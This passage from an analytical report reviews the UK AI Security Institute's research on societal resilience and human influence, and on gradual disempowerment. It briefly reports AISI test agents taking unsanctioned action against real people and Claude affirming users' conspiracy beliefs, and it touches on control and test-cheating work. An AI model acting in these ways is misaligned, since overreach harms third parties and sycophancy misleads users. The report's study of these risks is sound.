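### Partnerships with ElevenLabs and Microsoft

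In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, to explore the security and societal implications of voice AI. The partnership could help both research streams, because AISI's fraud tests had left out cloned voices and its persuasion experiments had people type. People may respond differently to a warm voice than to warm text, and text-based tests can't measure the advantage a scammer gains by sounding like the victim's daughter.

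The agreement with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards as well as societal resilience. Microsoft could be especially useful for research on overreliance because it sells AI assistants to offices and can see how people use them. With suitable privacy protections, AISI could use Microsoft's usage records to learn how often workers edit an assistant's draft before sending it, or whether they check drafts less over time. AISI cannot learn this from the lists of published agent tools that Stein analysed.

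Such agreements could also make AISI less independent. Khlaaf's warning that evaluators need insulation from industry applies here too, because AISI may have to publish unwelcome findings about its partners' products.

### How much did the two streams publish?

The table below counts posts on AISI's blog from 11 March 2025, when the first post after the renaming appeared, to 26 October 2026. Some posts have no team label on AISI's own list, so their labels come from an April 2026 copy of the blog feed. Eight posts still have no label.

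| Team label | Posts | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 20 | Partnerships, grants, announcements |
| Red Team | 12 | Attacks on safeguards; misbehaving models |
| Science of Evaluations | 6 | Better testing methods |
| Engineering | 6 | Testing software and its security |
| Cyber & Autonomous Systems | 5 | Hacking; self-replication |
| Human Influence | 4 | Persuasion, voters, flattery, disclosure |
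| Societal Resilience | 4 | Agent tools, crime, research plans |
| Control | 4 | Containing AI that may be untrustworthy |
| Model Transparency | 2 | Hidden abilities; oversight |
| Chem-Bio | 2 | AI models for biology |
| Other labels | 2 | Workplace productivity; limits of current AI |
| No label | 8 | Mostly hacking |

The five teams that work on attacks, control, transparency, hacking and biology published 25 posts, and the two societal streams published 8. Five unlabelled posts are also plainly about cyber risks, and counting them would make it 30 to 8. Two of the Societal Resilience posts are about crime, so only six of the 75 posts came from the societal streams and were about something else.

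Still, the renaming does not seem to have reduced the streams' share of posts. In the year before, 2 of 24 posts (about 8%) were mainly about AI's effects on society. Afterwards, the two streams accounted for 11% of posts, or slightly more counting the grants announcement and the productivity pilot, which AISI filed under other labels. The numbers are too small to show a real increase.

The streams were less visible in the second half of 2026. AISI published 18 posts between 9 June and 26 October, none from either stream. Many were about hacking, cheating in tests, or an incident in which AISI's own test agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The Human Influence team published a review of its first two years in December.

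But post counts are a weak measure of effort. A post about a new model's hacking skills may cover a short round of testing, while the political persuasion study, which had nearly 77,000 participants, also gets a single post. The month-long companionship trial, the personal advice trial and the contest with champion debaters have no posts of their own on the list. In the December review, the AI Security Institute said the Human Influence team's work amounted to dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants.

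By that measure, AISI has given human influence a fair amount of attention. The societal resilience stream has published less, and its main findings so far are about fraud and agents' tools.

### How AISI hopes to have an effect

In its 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute listed three main ways it wanted its research to make a difference. It would tell decision-makers in Britain and allied countries what it had found, help turn findings into international standards, and test companies' models so that the companies could fix problems.

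All three routes could work for the societal streams. AISI could brief the health department on emotional dependence, propose a standard for when a chatbot must admit to being AI, or send developers its sycophancy scores. AISI intends to use these routes, but showing an effect would require tracing a finding to the person who used it and then to something that person did differently.

### Findings that officials used

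AISI's cyber work is a good example. On 13 April 2026, it published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws. Two days later, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders that new models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

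The law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* reports that the ministers supported their case with AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. They also set out steps for organisations to protect themselves. The letter shows that ministers used the research, but not how many businesses followed the advice.

In December, two OpenAI models on their own broke into Zero Energy, a well-defended imitation of a company network. AISI had built it without planting a route for attackers to find. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

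The two societal streams have reached other public bodies mostly through joint work. The Bank of England collaborates on the research into agents' tools, the government's Future of Work Unit was involved in the productivity pilot, and law enforcement experts helped design the fraud tests. An organisation that helps plan a study is more likely to use it, but these collaborations are not evidence that the Bank changed a rule or that the police changed how they investigate fraud.

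AISI recommended reducing sycophancy by having models rephrase users' statements as questions. AI companies could adopt this quickly, but the recommendation isn't evidence that any did. If models become less sycophantic, AISI's advice will be only one of several possible reasons.

The public record probably omits some uses of the research, because AISI can brief ministers in private and companies do not always explain why they changed a model. It may also overrepresent cyber findings, since officials have to warn the public about attacks.

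Cyber findings are also easier to act on. When AISI reports that a model can break into a company's network, an agency is responsible for warning companies, and the companies know roughly what to do. Emotional dependence on chatbots has no equally obvious agency or remedy.

The results may also have given ministers little reason to hurry. Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier chatbots had no measurable effect on people's wellbeing over a month, and Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots helped voters learn about politics. If policymakers read these studies and decided not to act, that could be a sensible use of the evidence, but it would leave almost no trace.

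### What politicians noticed

Ministers have tended to describe AISI in terms of its security work. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd answered a question for the government in the House of Lords about giving AISI binding regulatory functions. In her answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she gave cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of the risks AISI studies. She didn't mention societal resilience or human influence.

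Her examples match the introduction to AISI's own research agenda almost word for word, so her answer is little evidence of what she personally thought of the two streams. The match shows how an institute's summary of its priorities can become the government's standard description of its work.

Some MPs had trouble reaching AISI. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to request an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July, and its request was not confirmed until that week. AISI was moving between departments that summer, so one slow reply does not prove that it avoids scrutiny. But MPs who want to question ministers about manipulation or dependence need to know what AISI has found. The agenda lists the rest of government, the US government and national security partners as those AISI informs, but not Parliament.

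By the autumn, the public argument about AISI was largely about regulation and powerful agents. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October article for PoliticsHome, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. Taylor described the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop increasingly powerful agents, but also as being in a delicate position.

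### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's most prominent intervention came a month later, on 29 November, when its directors sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. The next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

In the first passage, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

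Both passages are about whether people can control AI systems. They are closer to fears of an abrupt loss of control than to fears of citizens slowly losing influence over their institutions, although faster progress could cause either. Burnham chose the passages to answer a question about cyber-attacks and self-improving AI, so they show what he wanted to emphasise and do not summarise the letter.

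He then proposed four principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies:

1. People must have control at every level, which means that AI does what they want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing risks well, perhaps from inside the companies.
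4. Governments and developers should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while reducing its risks.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, states the central idea that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

AISI was clearly one of several influences on this announcement. Burnham told the committee that his intervention had come from the institute, as well as from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, pointed out that his committee had set out many of the same principles in a report two weeks earlier. The announcement is a negotiating position and does not yet oblige any company to do anything.

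None of the four principles, as Burnham stated them, mentions manipulation, emotional dependence or overreliance. The first could still cover some of these problems, because a chatbot that misleads its user is not doing what the user wants, and "control at every level" could include a single conversation. But Burnham did not say whose wishes should prevail when people disagree. For example, if a landlord's AI rejects a tenant as the landlord intended, the system is under human control even though the tenant has no control over it.

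The second and third principles might help the two streams more directly. Rapid incident reports could include cases where a companion app harmed a vulnerable user, and experts working inside a company might be able to study the usage records that AISI's researchers lack. Burnham described the experts' job as checking how developers manage risks, so their remit would need to cover effects on users as well as hacking and loss of control.

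## How closely does the research address gradual loss of human agency?

AISI's research addresses the loss of personal autonomy fairly closely, but covers people's loss of influence over their institutions much less. Its experiments measure how chatbots affect their users, which is most relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture. AISI has also published some work on jobs and AI agents that is relevant to the economy, but almost nothing on whether governments still need their citizens.

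AISI doesn't seem to use the term "gradual disempowerment", though it could study the subject without it. The phrase isn't in the titles or summaries on its list of posts up to late October 2026. It is also missing from the agenda's sections on the two streams, the July 2025 post on societal resilience and the trends report's chapter on society. AISI's researchers had probably heard the term, because the paper that named the hypothesis came out about three months before the agenda. They may have avoided it because it implies that the government's plans for AI adoption could end badly, or because they preferred narrower terms for things they could measure.

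### The economy, culture and the state

The table compares what Kulveit and colleagues expect with what AISI has published.

| Part of society | What the hypothesis predicts | What AISI measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI replaces workers, so firms no longer depend on people's labour and spending | Output on four workplace tasks; published tools for agents | Wages, bargaining power, who decides how work changes |
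| Culture | AI makes and spreads more of what people read, watch and believe, and keeps them company | Persuasion, attachment, advice, flattery, disclosure | How much culture people still create; effects that spread between people or take years |
| State | Governments need people less, so they respond to them less | Voters' knowledge and trust after using chatbots | Where taxes come from, officials' reliance on AI, whether policy still follows public opinion |
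| Links between them | Losses in one part cause losses in the others | No published results, only a plan to study how harm cascades | Research that follows people and institutions together |

The economic argument starts with wages, because people influence firms by working for them and spending what they earn. AISI's productivity pilot measured output, so it doesn't show whether workers are losing this influence. The count of agents' tools is a little more relevant, since an agent that can act may do a job without a person. But most of those tools are for programming, and the data don't show whether anybody lost work because of them.

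Government statisticians already measure how much of national income goes to workers, but AISI could help work out how much of any change is due to AI. For example, researchers could compare pay in occupations where agents can complete most tasks alone with pay in similar occupations where they can't. AISI's plan to test agents on workplace tasks would provide part of the data. Even so, the comparison could be falsely reassuring, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that wages might rise for a while before they collapse.

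AISI's work fits the cultural part of the hypothesis best. The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment* summarises a milder outcome, in which human culture may flourish but becomes marginal, and a harsher one, in which culture changes too fast for people to understand or influence it. One reason to expect either is that people lack "cultural antibodies", or established ways of dealing with AI's effects. AISI's studies of disclosure and flattery examine two situations where such defences would help.

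But culture also includes what people pass on to one another. An experiment that studies volunteers separately cannot detect a belief spreading from chatbot users to their friends, or measure whether AI-written songs leave human musicians without an audience. The AI Security Institute planned only to monitor AI's effect on the "information ecosystem".

For the state, the nearest evidence comes from the trial that compared chatbots with search engines. Luettgau and colleagues tested participants' political knowledge and asked about their trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology. Doing research with a chatbot had no different effect from using a search engine on people's trust, their political opinions or how often they switched sides on an issue.

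These results are reassuring about chatbots as a source of information, but trust is a poor measure of citizens' influence. Whether citizens trust a government can have little to do with whether it does what they want. The hypothesis is mainly about a government's incentives, such as whether it needs people to pay taxes and serve in the army.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces. Commanders will find AI systems faster than human operators and perhaps cheaper, so choosing not to use them may look irresponsible. As AI takes over more of the work, military operations could become too complex for people to oversee. Human soldiers can also refuse an order, and an open question in the paper is whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow for that kind of disobedience. AISI works with the defence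 ministry's scientists, but no post on its list is about this question.

There is also some evidence that AI could help people deal with the state. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* reports that a substantial share of people's political use of chatbots involves documents and dealings with institutions, the kind of work that public programmes often impose on citizens. If a chatbot helps a carer claim a benefit she would otherwise have given up on, she has more influence over how the state treats her. AISI doesn't seem to have measured such gains, although doing so would help test the most hopeful objection to the hypothesis.

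### The case for a close fit

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shares many of the concerns raised by Kulveit and colleagues. Its agenda includes delegated decisions, overreliance, emotional bonds with AI, lost autonomy and disruption of the labour market. In an advert for its Societal Impacts team, AISI said that AI's influence on behaviour could threaten both individual autonomy and the stability of society.

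AISI also recognised early on that testing models would not be enough. In *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, it acknowledged that it had so far concentrated on how models could be misused or cause accidental harm, and argued that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure around the models. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that people could lose influence even if every model does what its makers intend.

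Some researchers would go further and say that AISI's human influence team is studying where gradual disempowerment starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point, because people get their values from culture and use those values to govern the economy and the state. A distorted culture would lead to bad politics and then to bad regulation, which would speed up AI adoption and so distort culture further. If this is right, experiments on persuasion and companionship could give an early warning of disempowerment.

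The paper's evidence for this order is weak, though. It says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results, but researchers still dispute this, and the 2014 work it cites is too old to settle the question. The process could just as easily start with money, as it does in Kulveit and colleagues' account, where a company automates its work and then lobbies.

A more modest defence of AISI's approach is that any account of society-wide effects needs measurements of individuals. To estimate how chatbots might change a country's politics, researchers need to know how far one conversation moves one person, how long the effect lasts and how many people have such conversations. AISI has measured all three, at least roughly. Its experiments can also show cause and effect, which national statistics alone could not. If people across Britain became less confident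 in their own judgement, AI would be only one of many possible explanations.

*I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey about deferring to AI, feeling confident after only a brief review of its work, and struggling to do tasks without it. Daily users reported these habits most strongly. The post argues that people who hand their judgement to AI in this way could gradually lose agency, and that effective oversight takes more than formal responsibility for a decision. That is plausible, but the survey cannot show that AI caused the habits, since people who find their work difficult may use AI more often.

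### Why the fit is still loose

The AISI experiments are very short compared with the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Most involve a single conversation, and the longest lasted four weeks. When researchers contacted participants again months later, they were mostly measuring the lasting effects of one or two conversations. Someone who has consulted AI about every important choice for ten years may think quite differently from someone who has used it for a month, but a month-long study can't show whether they do.

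In many of the experiments, the AI also had instructions to influence people. The persuasion studies told it which position to argue for, and the companionship trial set how friendly it should be. This suits research on propaganda or manipulative products, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a manipulator. It could happen because firms automate to keep up with competitors, officials accept recommendations that are usually right, and voters ask AI for summaries of bills that are too long to read. The advice trial came closer to ordinary use, because most participants talked to a chatbot that wasn't set up to steer them in a particular direction.

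AISI's societal resilience team prefers to study harms that it can track and mitigate, which is reasonable for a small team with a long list of risks. But a slow loss of human influence over institutions is hard to track, and nobody has a concrete plan for stopping it, so the team would tend to leave it out even if it considered the danger serious.

The UK AI Security Institute set a similar limit in its trends report. It said that its position allowed it to identify societal effects closely tied to progress in AI's abilities, as opposed to "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The report's chapter on these effects covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure, and does not discuss wages.

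This distinction doesn't work well for gradual disempowerment, because some diffuse effects would result directly from better AI. Suppose an accounting firm finds that AI can do junior work and stops replacing staff who leave. Nobody loses a job, and there is no incident to report. But if thousands of firms do the same, young people lose bargaining power, and eventually fewer experienced accountants can check the AI's work. AISI's definition would exclude this effect because it is spread across so many firms, even though better AI caused it.

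AISI published its productivity pilot less than two months after the report, so the limit isn't a permanent ban on economic research. Leaving employment to economists and other parts of government may also be sensible, as long as somebody combines the results. Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned about how losses in the economy, culture and politics affect one another, and separate bodies could miss these effects if each studied only its own part.

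### Could chatbots swing an election?

AISI's own figures allow a rough calculation of how much chatbots could change public opinion. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 election. In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation moved people by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. If every one of those voters moved by that amount in the same direction, the average opinion of the whole electorate would change by:

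0.13 × 9.4 ≈ 1.2 points

This is a change in how strongly people agree with something, so converting it into votes requires another assumption. Suppose opinions on a policy are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and everyone above 50 votes for it. A push of 9.4 points would then move 9.4% of the chatbot users from below 50 to above it, or about 1.2% of all voters. Each switch subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the gap changes by about 2.4 percentage points. That would be enough to reverse a very close result, but not the 2016 referendum on EU membership, which Leave won by 3.8 points.

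The calculation makes several generous assumptions. It treats each voter's chatbot use as a nine-minute debate with an AI trying to persuade them. It also assumes that all the chatbots pushed the same way on the same issue, that the effect lasted until polling day, and that people would not have changed their minds without AI. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average shift among all voters |
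|---|---|
| Original calculation | 1.2 points |
| Every chatbot uses the most persuasive settings from the experiments (15.9 points) | 2.1 points |
| The vote takes place a month later, when 36% to 42% of the effect remains | 0.4 to 0.5 points |
| Chatbots push 63% of users one way and 37% the other | 0.3 points |
| Chatbots argue only in passing, with about a tenth of the effect | 0.1 points |
| Chatbots change opinions no more than the search engines people would have used instead | 0 points |

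The 63% and 37% come from the election survey. Among people who thought a chatbot had influenced their political outlook, 63% said it had moved them in a liberal direction. Velez and colleagues found that their quiet chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of an open conversation. The last row comes from the AISI trial in which people researched political issues. They came to agree more with progressive statements, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

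Other errors make the figures in the table too low. More people have started using chatbots since 2024, and if the share of voters who consult them about politics doubled, every figure above zero would double too. The calculation also leaves out people who hear an AI's argument second-hand from a friend. Still, a shift of well under a point seems more likely than one of 1.2 points, because most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information rather than a debate.

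About 40% of people in the survey who had used a chatbot for political information said it had some influence on their voting intentions. Of these, 79% said it had encouraged them to vote and 21% said it had discouraged them. People are poor judges of what influences them, but if these answers are roughly right, chatbots may have increased turnout.

Even a shift of ten points would not, by itself, mean that voters had lost control of their institutions. If the AI had deceived them, it would have wronged them and damaged the election. But officials would still count the votes, ministers would still have to act on the result, and voters could change their minds and vote the government out at the next election.

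The reverse can also happen. Imagine a town where no chatbot has persuaded anyone, 70% of residents vote for people instead of AI to decide who gets council housing, and the council agrees. But the housing officers left years ago, nobody else knows how to do the job, and the AI supplier's software runs the waiting list, repairs and rent accounts. The council cannot afford to rebuild the service, so nothing changes. The residents have lost control of housing, but a persuasion experiment in the town would find no effect.

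The supplier could make the town's problem worse by using a chatbot to convince residents that switching would be a disaster. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful organisations with special access to persuasive AI could use it to concentrate their power further. AISI's measurements would help researchers judge that danger, but researchers would also need to know who controls the chatbot and whether the public could still overrule them.

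### Evidence from real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and two outside groups, is the study that comes closest to connecting individual AI use with gradual disempowerment. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

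The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a local development that would destroy a forest. An AI could wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub, pressure her into putting the economy before nature when that isn't what she believes, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

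A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version then rated the potential for each of the three problems in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moderate and severe cases, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written.

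Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000. The study found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had done things they regretted or that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. The researchers think these last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

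The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, which kept the overall rate low. Even so, the researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

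In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner or someone they were pursuing, apparently sent its words with few or no changes, and came back for the next message, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. In another, users described elaborate conspiracies against them, and Claude told them they were right. Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by inventing falsehoods, so AISI's work on sycophancy is directly relevant.

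The study also supports AISI's interest in emotional dependence. Conversations in which users showed stronger signs of attachment to or reliance on Claude were more likely to have the potential to disempower them. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average, much as participants in Cheng's study preferred sycophantic replies.

Moderate and severe cases seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But this finding comes from conversations that users chose to send feedback on, not from the random sample. The researchers don't know what caused the rise. The kind of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have started to trust AI with more personal problems.

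The study also has limitations. In a test, Claude's rating was within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, a random guess would be that close at least half the time. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone became more dependent over several months. The study also covers only one company's product, and outsiders can't repeat it without Anthropic's data.

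The study shows much better than AISI's experiments how people use a chatbot when nobody is paying them, but AISI's experiments are better at showing the chatbot's effects because they have control groups. The two sets of figures on advice are compatible. Three-quarters of AISI's participants said they had followed personal advice, but someone who goes to bed earlier because a chatbot suggested it has not necessarily lost any control over their life.

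Sharma and colleagues suggest how these personal harms could affect whole institutions. Before AI replaces people at work, people without AI will probably have to compete with people who use it. If the AI users win because they are faster, but let AI make their value judgements, important work will increasingly reflect values that none of them really holds. For example, a newspaper might beat its rivals with AI-written editorials that take positions its editors wouldn't have taken themselves. The idea is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

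The researchers' definition also leaves out the central worry about institutions. They count people as empowered if those people see their situation accurately and act on their own values, even if their actions have no effect. The residents who failed to change their housing system would therefore count as fully empowered, because they understood the problem and voted for what they wanted. The researchers acknowledge that Kulveit and colleagues describe a more permanent and structural kind of disempowerment.

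### Measures that would come closer

Researchers could start to find out whether people are losing influence over institutions by testing whether organisations can take decisions back from AI. A hospital or council could switch off an AI system for a day, under safe conditions, and record how long staff take to resume its work, how much this costs and how many mistakes they make. If staff take longer each year, the decision to use AI is becoming harder to reverse. Researchers could also count how often staff overrule the system, although a low number might only mean that the system is usually right.

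Such tests would help distinguish dependence from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to a loss of agency. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. It proposes a scale for human agency from 0 to 1, but only as a conceptual shorthand. A single score would also hide how influence is distributed, since a country could score fairly high while a few executives make all the decisions.

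People can only take a task back from AI if they still know how to do it, so retesting them without AI, which the productivity pilot didn't do, would help here too. Researchers would need to choose the skills carefully, because losing one isn't always a problem. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The most important skills to test are those that people need to notice and correct an AI's mistakes. For a doctor, recognising a dangerous prescription matters more than being able to spell the drug's name without software.

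Another approach is to measure how much an institution still depends on people's consent. Researchers could take an action such as evicting a tenant or suspending someone's benefits, list everyone who has to cooperate, and count how many of them could stop it by refusing. If the number falls from ten to one, a single compliant official is enough to carry out the action. For armed forces, researchers could count how many people have to agree before a weapon fires. These counts would need some judgement, because an official who approves 500 automated decisions an hour can refuse any of them but doesn't have time to consider each one.

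Researchers could use tax records to track how much of a government's revenue comes from workers and how much from AI capital, which could show whether it still relies on its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, also makes the comparison with rentier states. But it exaggerates the usual consequences when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where governments have spent oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. A shift in revenue from workers to AI capital would therefore be a warning about people's influence, even if their living standards remained high.

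In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, former AISI adviser Peter Wallich said that small gaps don't look like a problem until they accumulate, and that government could gradually lose visibility and control as a result. Wallich, who now works at the Constellation Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and his colleagues use "AI safety debt" to mean the difference between the precautions an AI system has and those it needs. The article adds that AI is already influencing decisions about healthcare, welfare and taxes, often before anybody has explicitly approved its role.

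Wallich was giving his own views, not AISI's, and the article gives no figures for the size of the debt. He was also talking mainly about whether the government can control its AI systems, not whether citizens can control the government. But the first affects the second, because officials who can't trace how a system reached a decision will struggle to explain it to the person it harmed or to change it when voters ask.

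A government department could measure this debt by keeping a register of every task in which AI affects a decision. For each task, it would record who approved the use of AI, when a person last checked the results properly, and whether staff could still do the work themselves. AISI said in July 2025 that it wanted to map unapproved uses of AI, so the register would fit its plans.

AISI could then run an experiment more relevant to gradual disempowerment than another study of single conversations. In a department with many offices that do the same job, researchers could randomly assign half the offices to work without AI one day a week and let the rest use it every day. After a year or two, they could give both groups cases that contain AI errors and compare how many each group catches, then switch the AI off and see which offices can still do the work.
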